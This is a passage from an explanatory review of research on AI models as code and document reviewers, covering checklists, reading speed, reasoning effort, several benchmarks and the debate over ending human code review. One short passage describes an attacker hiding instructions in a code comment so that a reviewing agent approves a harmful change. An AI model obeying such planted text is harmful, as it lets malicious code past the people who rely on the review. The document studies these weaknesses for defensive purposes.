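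Every planted flaw was on the checklist, which is the best possible case for one, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to flaws missing from the list. The warning also worked better for some models than for others. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, found every flaw in the code but still objected to 38 of the 48 sound programs.

### Who writes the list

A model that writes its own checklist may leave out the types of error it tends to overlook. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a case where Claude models wrote the instructions for a system of seven AI agents, then wrote a seven-point checklist and used it to audit those instructions. The checks included whether version numbers agreed and whether one agent's output had the field names that the next agent expected. Nine rounds of audits, with repairs between rounds, found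 51 defects in about 7,150 lines, with none found in the ninth round.

The audits found the last defect, a serious one, in round eight. One agent recorded a bug's urgency as "priority_score", but the next agent looked for "fix_priority", so it might have sorted its work wrongly without any error message. In the first two rounds, the model read only one file at a time. It found all five mismatches of this kind after it began reading several files together. A question about matching names does little to help a reader who sees only one of the two files.

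Calboreanu changed the procedure during the audits and finalized it only afterwards, so the falling number of defects does not measure how well the checklist worked. Claude found no more errors with this list in the ninth round, but the instructions may still have contained some.

He then gave the final checklist to models from four companies, along with a short document containing five planted defects. On average, each model found between four and five of them, with at most 1.3 spurious findings per run. Calboreanu takes this as evidence against shared blind spots. But all the models used the same checklist, and all five defects were of types the earlier audits had found, so the test could not reveal a type that Claude had left off the list.

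Checklists written for people may also be too vague for a model. Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) give the example "Are there any redundant classes?" in *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*. An experienced engineer knows what counts as redundant, but Fukuda and colleagues argue that a model needs to be told which parts of the document to examine and by what criteria.

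Researchers working with experienced engineers at Fujitsu divided design review into 11 perspectives, such as consistency, ambiguity and feasibility. They sorted these by whether a newcomer could do the check and whether it required more than one document. They considered the general-purpose models of the time suitable only for the checks a newcomer could do. Their prompt for ambiguity, for example, tells the model to list every double negative.

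Their experiment tested only the consistency check, and it measured the benefit of converting spreadsheet tables into a format the model could read more easily. It therefore provides no evidence that dividing a review into 11 perspectives finds more defects.

### Roles and requests for repairs

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as "You are a skeptical reviewer." Ulesov and colleagues tried four roles with DeepSeek's model, keeping the list and the warning.

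| Role | Flaws found (of 48) | False alarms (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 48 | 0 |
| Quantitative reviewer | 48 | 1 |
| Skeptical reviewer | 48 | 5 |
| Risk manager | 46 | 6 |

The two more suspicious roles raised 11 of the 12 false alarms. They found no additional flaws, but the auditor had already found all 48. A skeptical role might be worth its false alarms on harder material, where the auditor would miss some flaws.

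Asking a reviewer to justify and repair its findings can also make it more likely to find fault. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models pairs of short programs, one correct and one with a bug, and asked whether each met its requirement. In one prompt they asked only for yes or no, and in a longer one they also asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

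On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs with the short prompt and 451 with the longer one. It also accepted fewer faulty programs. The longer prompt therefore made GPT-4o more likely to reject a program, whether or not it was correct. In Ulesov's experiment, by contrast, adding the list raised recall and reduced false alarms, so it improved the model's judgement.

The result fits Fagan's rule against discussing repairs, though perhaps for a different reason. In Jin and Chen's longer prompt, the model gives its verdict before it writes any repair, so writing the repair cannot have interfered with the verdict. The instructions describe at length what to do after a "no", which may bias the model toward that answer.

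### Dividing the work among model reviewers

Companies have also built software that takes a model through a specialized review. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compared two such programs for security review with a direct request to the same model. OpenAI's program lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model reported nothing in cases where a direct request had found the flaw. Anthropic's program raised the recall of Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points. OpenAI's program cost about five times as much as a direct request, and Anthropic's about ten times. The experiment did not measure false-alarm rates, so OpenAI's program may have prevented some false alarms.

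Moreira tested whether separate tasks lead a model to different defects. In her method, a model designs a program and then criticizes the design through up to 19 "lenses", such as security of control, ethical effects or hidden assumptions. Across 12 projects, the model reported 1,100 findings. With every lens, it found something that it found with no other, and on average only 11 percent of the defects found with one lens also turned up with another. Moreira had expected the lenses for assumptions and for architecture to overlap most, but they had no defects in common.

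The overlap depends on when two findings count as the same defect. By the model's own judgement, the 1,100 findings covered 1,029 different defects. When Moreira merged any two findings that at least one of the judges considered the same, only 668 remained, though every lens still reported some that no other lens did. A false alarm raised by only one lens would also count as unique to it.

The model also has to choose which lenses to use. Given the same designs, other models agreed with the original choice between 74 and 91 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about six lenses with unclear descriptions. For example, one model rejected the ethics lens, which is meant for automated decisions about people, because the program classified security certificates.

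Moreira's experiment did not include 19 general reviews by the same model for comparison. Those would also have produced some unique findings. Li, Dam and Ahmed did compare divided and undivided work, and found that dividing it did not improve GPT-4o-mini's results.

Porter's experiment would be easy to repeat with current models. Three sessions could review a document with the same general request, three with the same checklist, and three with a different scenario each. Researchers could include both documents with known faults and sound documents, then compare how many different faults each group found and how many false alarms it raised. A fourth group of three sessions, all using the same scenario, would show whether any gain came from the procedure or from dividing the work.

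## Reading speed and the effort spent on a review

A reviewer in a hurry can answer every question on a checklist without looking anything up. Fagan and later writers on inspection therefore set limits on how fast and for how long people should read. Only some of the reasons for those limits apply to models.

### Lines per hour

For systems code, Fagan planned for inspectors to cover 125 lines an hour when preparing alone and 150 in the meeting. He limited meetings to two hours, so inspectors could cover about 300 lines in each. For people who review their own work, the usual limit is 200 lines an hour.

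Fagan's best-known recall figure, 82 percent, comes from a COBOL program at Aetna. Inspectors there read 709 statements an hour to prepare for the code inspection and covered 539 an hour in the meetings, more than three times as fast as Fagan planned for systems code. Business programs may be easier to read than operating systems, so a sensible speed depends on the material.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested the limit of 200 lines an hour on two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programs came from the Personal Software Process, the course that Vallespir and Nichols also studied. Reviewers who kept to the limit found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

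Kemerer and Paulk found that review speed still mattered after they accounted for the developer's ability and other parts of the process. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, and mixed models, which can also account for lasting differences between people.

*An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), an earlier thesis on data from the same course, shows how faster reviews compare.

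| Review | Programming language | Faster than 200 lines an hour (% of defects found) | 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | C | 48 | 67 |
| Design | C++ | 50 | 57 |
| Code | C | 42 | 52 |
| Code | C++ | 44 | 53 |

Slower reviews did better in every row, though the difference for C++ designs could be due to chance. In Paulk's regressions for code reviews, each extra hour per 1,000 lines was associated with roughly two to four more percentage points of defects found. Slowing from 200 lines an hour to 100 adds five hours per 1,000 lines, which would correspond to a gain of roughly 10 to 20 points. Paulk found no speed at which the results clearly jumped, so 200 is a convenient round number. Speed, ability, program size and coding time together explained only about a tenth of the variation between code reviews, and less of it between design reviews.

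### Whether slow reading is the cause

The engineers chose their own speeds, so the slow readers may have been more careful in general. Paulk measured ability by the quality of each engineer's first three programs, which is only a rough guide to how well someone reviews. Recording and perhaps repairing defects also takes time, so a review that finds many looks slow in the log. Difficult code could instead make the data understate the benefit of reading slowly, if people slow down for it and still miss more of its defects.

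Paulk also analysed 162 code inspections from a company with a long-established inspection process, and found no clear benefit from going slower. Teams that went faster than 250 lines an hour found 72 percent of the defects, compared with 61 percent for slower teams, a difference that could be due to chance. He suggests that the company's many other quality checks made up for weak inspections. That could explain why few defects reached customers, but not why the faster inspections caught at least as large a share of defects as the slower ones. The teams may have sped up only when the code was easy.

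NASA's data are similarly mixed. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) compared inspections that kept to the agency's recommended number of pages per hour with those that did not. Before 1995, inspections within the guideline found an average of 15.6 defects, and the others found 7.4. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, though only 23 of these later inspections had followed the guideline. An earlier version of the analysis had found a benefit in the later data too, but it disappeared after Shull and Seaman discovered that some NASA centres had recorded person-hours instead of the length of the meeting. In the combined data, inspections at the recommended pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work.

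The most widely quoted limits for modern code review come from Cisco, where 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months. Smart Bear, which sells the review software they used, analysed the data and summarized the results in an article for CM Crossroads. The article recommends limiting each review to 200 to 400 lines, at a maximum of 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The Cisco reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each, so many of those lines must have been in reviews well above the recommended size.

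Smart Bear judged reviews by the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, which can change even when recall does not. Suppose a reviewer finds the only two defects in a 100-line change, then the only five in a 1,000-line change that mostly moves code around. Recall is 100 percent both times, but the density falls from 20 to 5. The article treats low density as a sign of poor reviewing when a change is long, but as a sign that the author had already removed the defects when the author annotated the change beforehand. Smart Bear concluded the latter after reading 300 reviews of annotated changes.

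The same problem affects *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990). In 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, teams found fewer defects per page when they had more pages to cover. Even trained teams spent 1.1 staff hours finding each defect, about twice the 0.5 hours they spent fixing and checking it.

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) found a very weak overall relation between the number of files in a proposed code change and whether bugs turned up after review. Bugs turned up later in more than 60 percent of changes to two or three files, 35 percent of changes to ten, and more than 59 percent of the largest. If large changes overwhelmed reviewers, small changes should have had the lowest rate.

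Slow reading probably helps people, since a reader needs time to work out what a line does. The evidence for any particular limit on reading speed is much weaker.

### Fatigue and attention

Review sessions are limited in length because reviewers tire, as Fagan had observed in his teams. Shull and Seaman found that inspections longer than two hours turned up more defects in total but fewer per hour of work. Fatigue could explain this, but so could teams finding the easy defects first. Smart Bear's one-hour limit comes partly from arithmetic, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take an hour, but the article also cites other research on concentration.

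A model does not tire, and a new session carries nothing over from the last one, so it does not need a break. Review time is also a poor measure of how careful a review was, because the same computation runs faster on better hardware.

The limit on lines per hour is meant to give each line enough attention, which can also vary when a model does the review. A developer could give the model a 1,200-line change all at once or 300 lines at a time, and could also have it reason for longer before answering or read the whole change four times. A person who slows down may be doing all of these at once, but an experimenter can vary them separately in a model.

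### How much material the model gets at once

AI reviewers are less likely to catch a given bug in a larger code change. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the odds that a reviewer caught a known bug fell by about 40 percent for each standard deviation increase in the size of the change, measured on a logarithmic scale. A bug with a 60 percent chance of detection in one change would have a 47 percent chance in a change one standard deviation larger. The analysis controlled for the type and severity of the bug, but large changes may differ from small ones in other ways.

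Few of the failures came from skipping a file. The reviewers opened the file with the bug in 96 percent of runs, reported some problem in that file in 80 percent, and identified the actual bug in 56 percent.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far steeper decline. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 fell from 0.66 on changes of under ten lines to 0.04 on changes of over 150. But they planted the bugs in the small changes, all of which were 40 lines or shorter, and took the long changes from real projects. The drop could come from the length, from real bugs being harder to find, or from the answer key for the real changes, which a program extracted from the lines that each bug fix altered.

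A longer input can by itself make a model perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. Two small models sometimes failed problems they could solve in the short version, even when they could still retrieve all the evidence. Both models are old and the problems did not involve review, but the experiment changed only the length of the input.

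Kumar and colleagues recommend splitting long changes into smaller pieces before the review, but each piece gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm. Splitting also hides errors that involve more than one part. In Calboreanu's audits, the model found the mismatched field names only once it read several files together. In the code review experiment, the odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times higher when it was visible in the change itself than when finding it required reading other files, running the program or knowing the project. A limit of 200 lines per call would be a mistake if it also kept the reviewer from opening the rest of the code.

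### How long the model reasons

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Researchers can therefore have the same model review the same material with more or less effort, an experiment missing from the studies of programmers.

Pandit and colleagues did this with their olympiad solutions. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of correct steps it approves and the share of wrong steps it catches, so a model that objects to every step scores zero. Going from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's score rose by about 12 percent from its low-effort level. A model that approves nearly everything can gain a little by objecting more often, even at random, but random objections could have raised the two gpt-oss scores only to about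 66. Differences between readers or in the material can't explain the gains either. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of attention than anything in the human data.

More reasoning helped with code too. In the code review experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, went from catching about 36 percent of the bugs at the lowest reasoning setting to about 57 percent at the highest, while the cost rose 23-fold. That is a gain of between four and five percentage points for each doubling of the cost. The experiment did not count false alarms, so we don't know how many came with the extra bugs.

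When a model seems to review more carefully, it may partly just be more willing to report what it notices. When the researchers prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to be comprehensive, its top five findings caught 5 to 6 percentage points more of the bugs, at roughly the same cost. It also listed about 50% more findings. The standard prompt had encouraged it to report only important findings, so it may have already noticed some of these bugs and left them out. Prompting Claude Opus 5 to be comprehensive barely helped, as it already wrote longer lists.

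Comparing different models has the same problem as comparing self-chosen reading speeds. Half of Claude Opus 5's reviews ended by turn 35, while half of GPT-5.6 Sol's ended by turn 17, where a turn is one round of reading, searching or running code. Opus 5 also found more bugs, but the extra turns may be more a sign that it is a better reviewer than the reason it is one.

How much extra effort helps a review also depends on the error. Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning did not consistently make models stricter about their own code. A model that starts from a false belief can reason at any length without correcting it.

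### How many times the model reads

Repeated passes use about as much compute as longer reasoning but don't have the same effect. Pandit's team tried to match one careful reading by gpt-oss-20B with a majority vote among 4 to 16 quick ones. The vote did hardly better than a single quick reading. The team suggests that the model needs time to think about each step, and that many rushed judgements can't replace it. The voting rule also matters, because a majority vote discards any error the model notices in only one of four readings.

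*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a rule that rejects a proof if any of several runs reports an error, so adding runs tends to raise recall and lower precision. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound proofs in one run, eight independent runs together will reject 34 percent of them.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that shows both effects, using 83 published scientific papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. One pass by OpenAI's o3 found 18 percent of the errors, and four passes together found 38 percent. If all the errors had been equally hard to find and the passes independent, four would have found 56 percent, so the model would probably have missed some errors however many passes it made. Only 6 percent of its findings matched a known error, which works out at three or four false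 alarms per paper in each pass. Compared with one pass, four raised the chance of catching a given error by 20 percentage points, but they could leave a reader with a dozen or more false alarms per paper to check, before removing duplicates.

Pooling reviews helped less in code review. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of bugs caught by 2 to 5 percentage points at about 3.5 times the cost, and combining five raised it by about 5 points at 5.5 times the cost. Each doubling of cost therefore added roughly two points, less than half of what Luna gained from longer reasoning. But Sol was already reasoning at a high setting and had less room to improve. Farrag likewise gained only four points from two extra readings of a design document.

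Extra passes can also check findings instead of searching for more. The method in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits a proof into pieces of different sizes, has a model propose errors in each piece, and then has a validator vote on every proposed error, 16 times in one set of tests. The size of the pieces, the search effort and the number of votes can be set separately, so a team can search more if it is missing errors or add votes if it is getting too many false alarms.

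## AI code reviewers in 2026 and the people who use their findings

More effort helps a reviewer only if it can recognize an error. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* presents CRBugBench, an October 2026 benchmark that measures how often AI code reviewers recognize bugs. Its 1,000 proposed changes come from 98 open-source projects, and each change introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers spotted half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and people reported the other half afterwards. The AI reviewers are agents that can search the project's files and run commands. They get the change with its title and description but aren't told that it contains a bug.

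### Reaching the file without finding the bug

The agents nearly always opened the faulty file but often failed to identify the bug. Out of 100 runs by six large models, about 4 never reached the file, 15 reached it and reported nothing there, 24 reported something else, and 56 identified the bug. Only about 4 of the 44 misses happened because the agent didn't reach the file, so the researchers blame diagnosis rather than search.

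Finding the right file takes little skill, because the change that introduced the bug lists the files it touches. The analysis also tracks only files, and some are long, so an agent may have opened the right one without considering the faulty line. Some of the 24 other reports may describe real bugs that nobody has recorded. Claude Opus 5, the best of the six, reported a problem in the faulty file in 91.9 percent of runs and identified the bug in 75 percent.

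Many of the missed bugs depended on something outside the change, such as a rule elsewhere in the project or the behaviour of an external library. The researchers also built 800 tasks from two private company codebases, where the models' performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs in the private code were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. That difference explains about a fifth of the drop. The models had never seen the private code in training, which may explain some of the rest.

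Agents also did worse on changes meant to fix a bug. Their odds of finding a new bug in such a change were about half their odds in a change that added a feature. The researchers suspect that the agents concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it might break.

### Running the code and believing the author

An agent that suspects a bug can often check by running the code, but the agents seldom did. They spent 39 percent of their turns reading files, 36 percent searching, and 8 percent running code. Opus 5 ran code in somewhat more of its turns, 9.7 percent, which helped it find a few bugs that the others missed. When it reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them, and found that the code got a video ID from livestream pages in only two of nine cases.

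Without such a check, an agent may accept the author's account of the code. Every model approved a faulty condition in one change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers. A comment next to the code and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did not implement it. In another case, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. These examples come from 20 cases that the researchers read closely, so they don't show how common the problem is.

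IBM kept authors from reading out their own work because an author's interpretation can hide an error. A code comment can pass that interpretation on to a new reviewer. But an author's claim can also help, as it did in an experiment by Luo and colleagues, where a reviewer read what the agent said its code would do and then tested whether it did.

### Longer lists and more noise

The prompt asking for comprehensive findings helped GPT-5.6 Sol but hardly helped Opus 5. It also raised the recall of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by four to six percentage points, counting only each agent's top five findings.

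Combining several reviews by Sol brought smaller gains at a higher cost, and combining reviews by three different models did no better. When a lead agent handed parts of the review to other agents, they found 6 percentage points more of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but 3.7 points fewer of those the humans had caught.

CRBugBench counts only known bugs, so adding useless comments to the end of its list doesn't lower an agent's score. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured those comments too. It tested two ways of reviewing 174 changes to established Python projects, each change with a known bug. In the first, a model read the change once. In the second, it reread the change and its own comments and looked for bugs it had missed. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise (wrong, irrelevant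 or trivial comments). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rates the paper reports.

| Model | Method | Known bugs found (%) | Comments per change | Noise comments per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | one reading | 27.0 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | repeated search | 32.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | one reading | 18.4 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | repeated search | 27.6 | 8.6 | 4.5 |

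The models found more bugs when they searched again, but GPT-5.2 added about 16 noise comments for each extra bug, and the smaller GPT-5-mini added about 35. A model told that it has missed something evidently tends to report something, whether or not the problem is real. GPT-5.2 also made fewer comments in total after searching again, so it must have dropped many valid suggestions. Both models are about a year old, so current reviewers may do better. The noise counts also rely on a single model's judgment.

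### Accept or reject

In an automated pipeline, a reviewer may only have to accept or reject a piece of work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested how well ten models make this decision. Each model first worked through chains of 20 coding requests, starting each new request from the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers determined whether each result was correct.

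The review test used 109 wrong implementations by each model, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. That makes 2,180 items, and all ten models reviewed every one. The reviewer got the finished code in its repository, with all signs of the author removed, but not the hidden tests. It could write and run its own tests and make up to 60 model calls before accepting, rejecting or abstaining.

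| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted (%) | Correct code rejected (%) | Pairs judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 | 41.5 | 12.9 |
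| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6 | 57.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 | 8.6 |

Seven reviewers accepted nearly everything, and the three from OpenAI rejected correct code about as often as wrong code. Suppose 80 of 100 changes are correct. If Opus 5.5 reviewed them, about 83 percent of the changes it accepted would be correct, a gain of less than three percentage points. GPT-6 Astra would reject more than half of the changes, and about 80 percent of those it accepted would be correct, the same as before the review.

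Some errors were not visible from the request alone. In 38.5 percent of cases where a chain went wrong for the first time, the new feature passed all its own tests and the change broke only something that had worked before. Most of the reviewed errors arose in code with no earlier failure, so many of them are probably like this. A reviewer that judged the code only against the latest request could easily miss them, because it would have to know that the old behaviour was still wanted.

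The hidden tests were sometimes at fault too. A model reran doubtful cases from the chains and classified 795 of the 4,787 failures (17 percent) as the result of tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Even if reviewers could see neither kind of error and the two never overlapped, a perfect reviewer would still have caught about 45 percent of the wrong implementations. Opus 5.5 caught at most 23 percent, and the other lenient reviewers caught 11 percent or less. The test may therefore exaggerate how bad these reviewers are, but hidden requirements cannot explain most of their failure.

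The OpenAI models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models', although nothing identified the code as theirs. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations. A model that misreads the request once probably misreads it again when it checks the result, as with the medical images in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

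### What a failing test adds

Being able to run code does not by itself let an AI reviewer find errors reliably. In 94 to 98 percent of the BOBA reviews, the model wrote and ran tests, but in only 2 to 13 percent of pairs did the wrong implementation fail those tests and the correct one pass. The models' tests also missed errors when the models were writing code. They ran tests before 97 percent of their submissions, but when the last run passed, the submission still failed the hidden tests 8.3 percent of the time, nearly the same as the 8.6 percent for all submissions.

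In one example from the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol was working on cleo, a library for building command-line programs. One request had it add three labels for programmers to attach to functions, two of which also had to work alone. The next request asked for a way to combine the labels. The model started a new conversation with no memory of the previous one and searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It found that the labels were new, concluded that there was nothing to preserve, and rewrote them. It tested the combined form, and all 41 visible tests for that part of the program passed. But the labels no longer worked alone, and two hidden tests from the earlier request failed. Five of the other models avoided this mistake on their first attempt.

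The model's tests could not expose the error because they relied on the same false assumption as the code. The hidden tests came from people who knew what the labels had to do. When one of those tests fails, the result doesn't depend on whether a person or the model judges the code to be wrong.

Cuadron and Gupta measured how often models could repair their code when told only that it had failed verification. The models had one chance to repair the code after each failed request. Five models working in one long conversation fixed between 29 and 45 percent of their failures. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 23 to 31 percent when the fault remained.

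The bare message indicates that there is an error but not where it is. With repeated use of it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 went from repairing about 30 percent of failures after one round to between 54 and 59 percent after eight. Naming the failing tests once, which gives a rough location for the error, achieved as much as about three rounds of the bare message.

Across all ten models, a message after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working feature broke, by 3 to 9 points. False alarms did little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly told two OpenAI models that correct work had failed, about 98 percent of the needless repairs left it working. Reviewers in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues broke a larger share of working programs, perhaps because they could not run the code.

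Models are also not yet dependable at writing tests. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the request, without seeing any implementation. Only 30 to 56 percent of these sets of tests accepted the developers' own correct code. Someone reading a test result doesn't have to judge whether the code is correct, but the result still depends on the test writer's judgment of what the program should do.

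### The case for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper with no new experiment, argues that coding agents now make routine human review unnecessary. Monperrus claims that agents can serve all four goals of code review faster and more cheaply: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge, and keeping a team aware of changes. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and AI tools are increasing the amount of code they have to read. In his view, people who review AI-written code end up approving it because it looks right and the tests pass.

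His main evidence is SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Agents went from resolving under 2 percent of them to over 80 percent. But each task begins with a description of the problem, which a reviewer doesn't have, so SWE-bench mostly measures correction. The BOBA results show that a model can be much better at correcting errors than at finding them, since Opus 5.5 completed 84 percent of the requests but accepted 77 percent of wrong implementations.

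Monperrus also cites a Microsoft paper which concluded that human code reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep ones. The data behind CRBugBench partly support this. After removing trivial and rejected comments, the researchers sampled 8,639 discussions from human code reviews and kept 865 as bugs that the developers then fixed. That is a low share, about one in ten, but these were real bugs that people caught before the project accepted the code. Monperrus also criticizes human reviewers for approving code because it looks right, and the Selenium case shows that an agent can do the same.

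He accepts that a model may have the same blind spots when it reviews code as when it writes it. He proposes using several independent agents, based on different models and prompts, and requiring them all to agree before a change goes through. He recommends specialized models for security, and he also wants reviewers that can report uncertainty.

Consensus helps only if the agents miss different errors, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models often make the same mistakes. Requiring consensus also produces more false alarms. If a pipeline required approval from both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and their judgements in the BOBA test were independent, the pair would approve 31 percent of the wrong implementations and only 38 percent of the correct ones.

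An attacker could also hide instructions in a code comment to make the reviewing agent approve a harmful change. Human reviewers do not have this problem, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved it.

His proposal is milder than its title suggests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. The CRBugBench paper supports letting agents work unsupervised only on narrow, low-stakes changes. Both sides would automate some reviews, and they disagree mainly about how many changes are routine enough to review without a human.

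### Who reviews AI-written code on GitHub

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million changes that AI agents proposed on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. AI tools reviewed at least 248,641 of them (8.8 percent). The number of these AI-reviewed changes rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

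The product that wrote a change usually reviewed it too. At least one review came from the same product for 208,145 of the changes and from a different product for 45,269, with some changes counted in both groups. The choice of reviewer seems to depend on what each company builds into its tools. GitHub's Copilot reviewed 96 percent of its own changes that had an AI review, while other products nearly always reviewed those by Claude Code and Cursor. A product can run on more than one model, so these figures do not measure how often a model reviewed its own work, but they show that few teams have set up the cross-model review that Monperrus recommends.

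The first AI review typically arrived within minutes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not measure how many bugs anyone found, and they counted only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed the same changes. Earlier research they cite reports that developers accept only a minority of the suggestions from CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* mentions a study of 4,335 changes in industry where developers acted on many automated comments but complained about faulty and irrelevant ones. The changes also took longer to complete on average.

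### People who start from a model's list

CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024, was an early attempt to combine people and models. OpenAI trained it to criticize code partly by having people insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by filtering its findings.

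A later controlled experiment with 29 professional developers helps explain why people may add so little. Some reviewed code in the usual way, while others started from a model's review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that the second group looked mainly at the places flagged in that review. They found more minor problems than the first group but no more serious ones, saved no time, and felt no more confident in the result.

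In CRBugBench, combining the best agent's list of bugs with the human reviewers' list caught about ten more bugs in every hundred than the agent alone. The reviewers had never seen the agent's findings. The gain may not carry over to people who work from those findings, because someone who looks mainly where the agent has pointed is likely to miss many of the extra bugs.

In CRBugBench, human reviewers were better than the agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. An agent's list of findings is therefore most likely to draw people's attention away from maintainability problems, which they are good at finding.

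Fagan had his inspectors study the material alone before they met. A team using an AI reviewer could do something similar by having a person read the change before opening the model's list of findings. This takes as long as an ordinary review, but the 29 developers saved no time by starting with the list.
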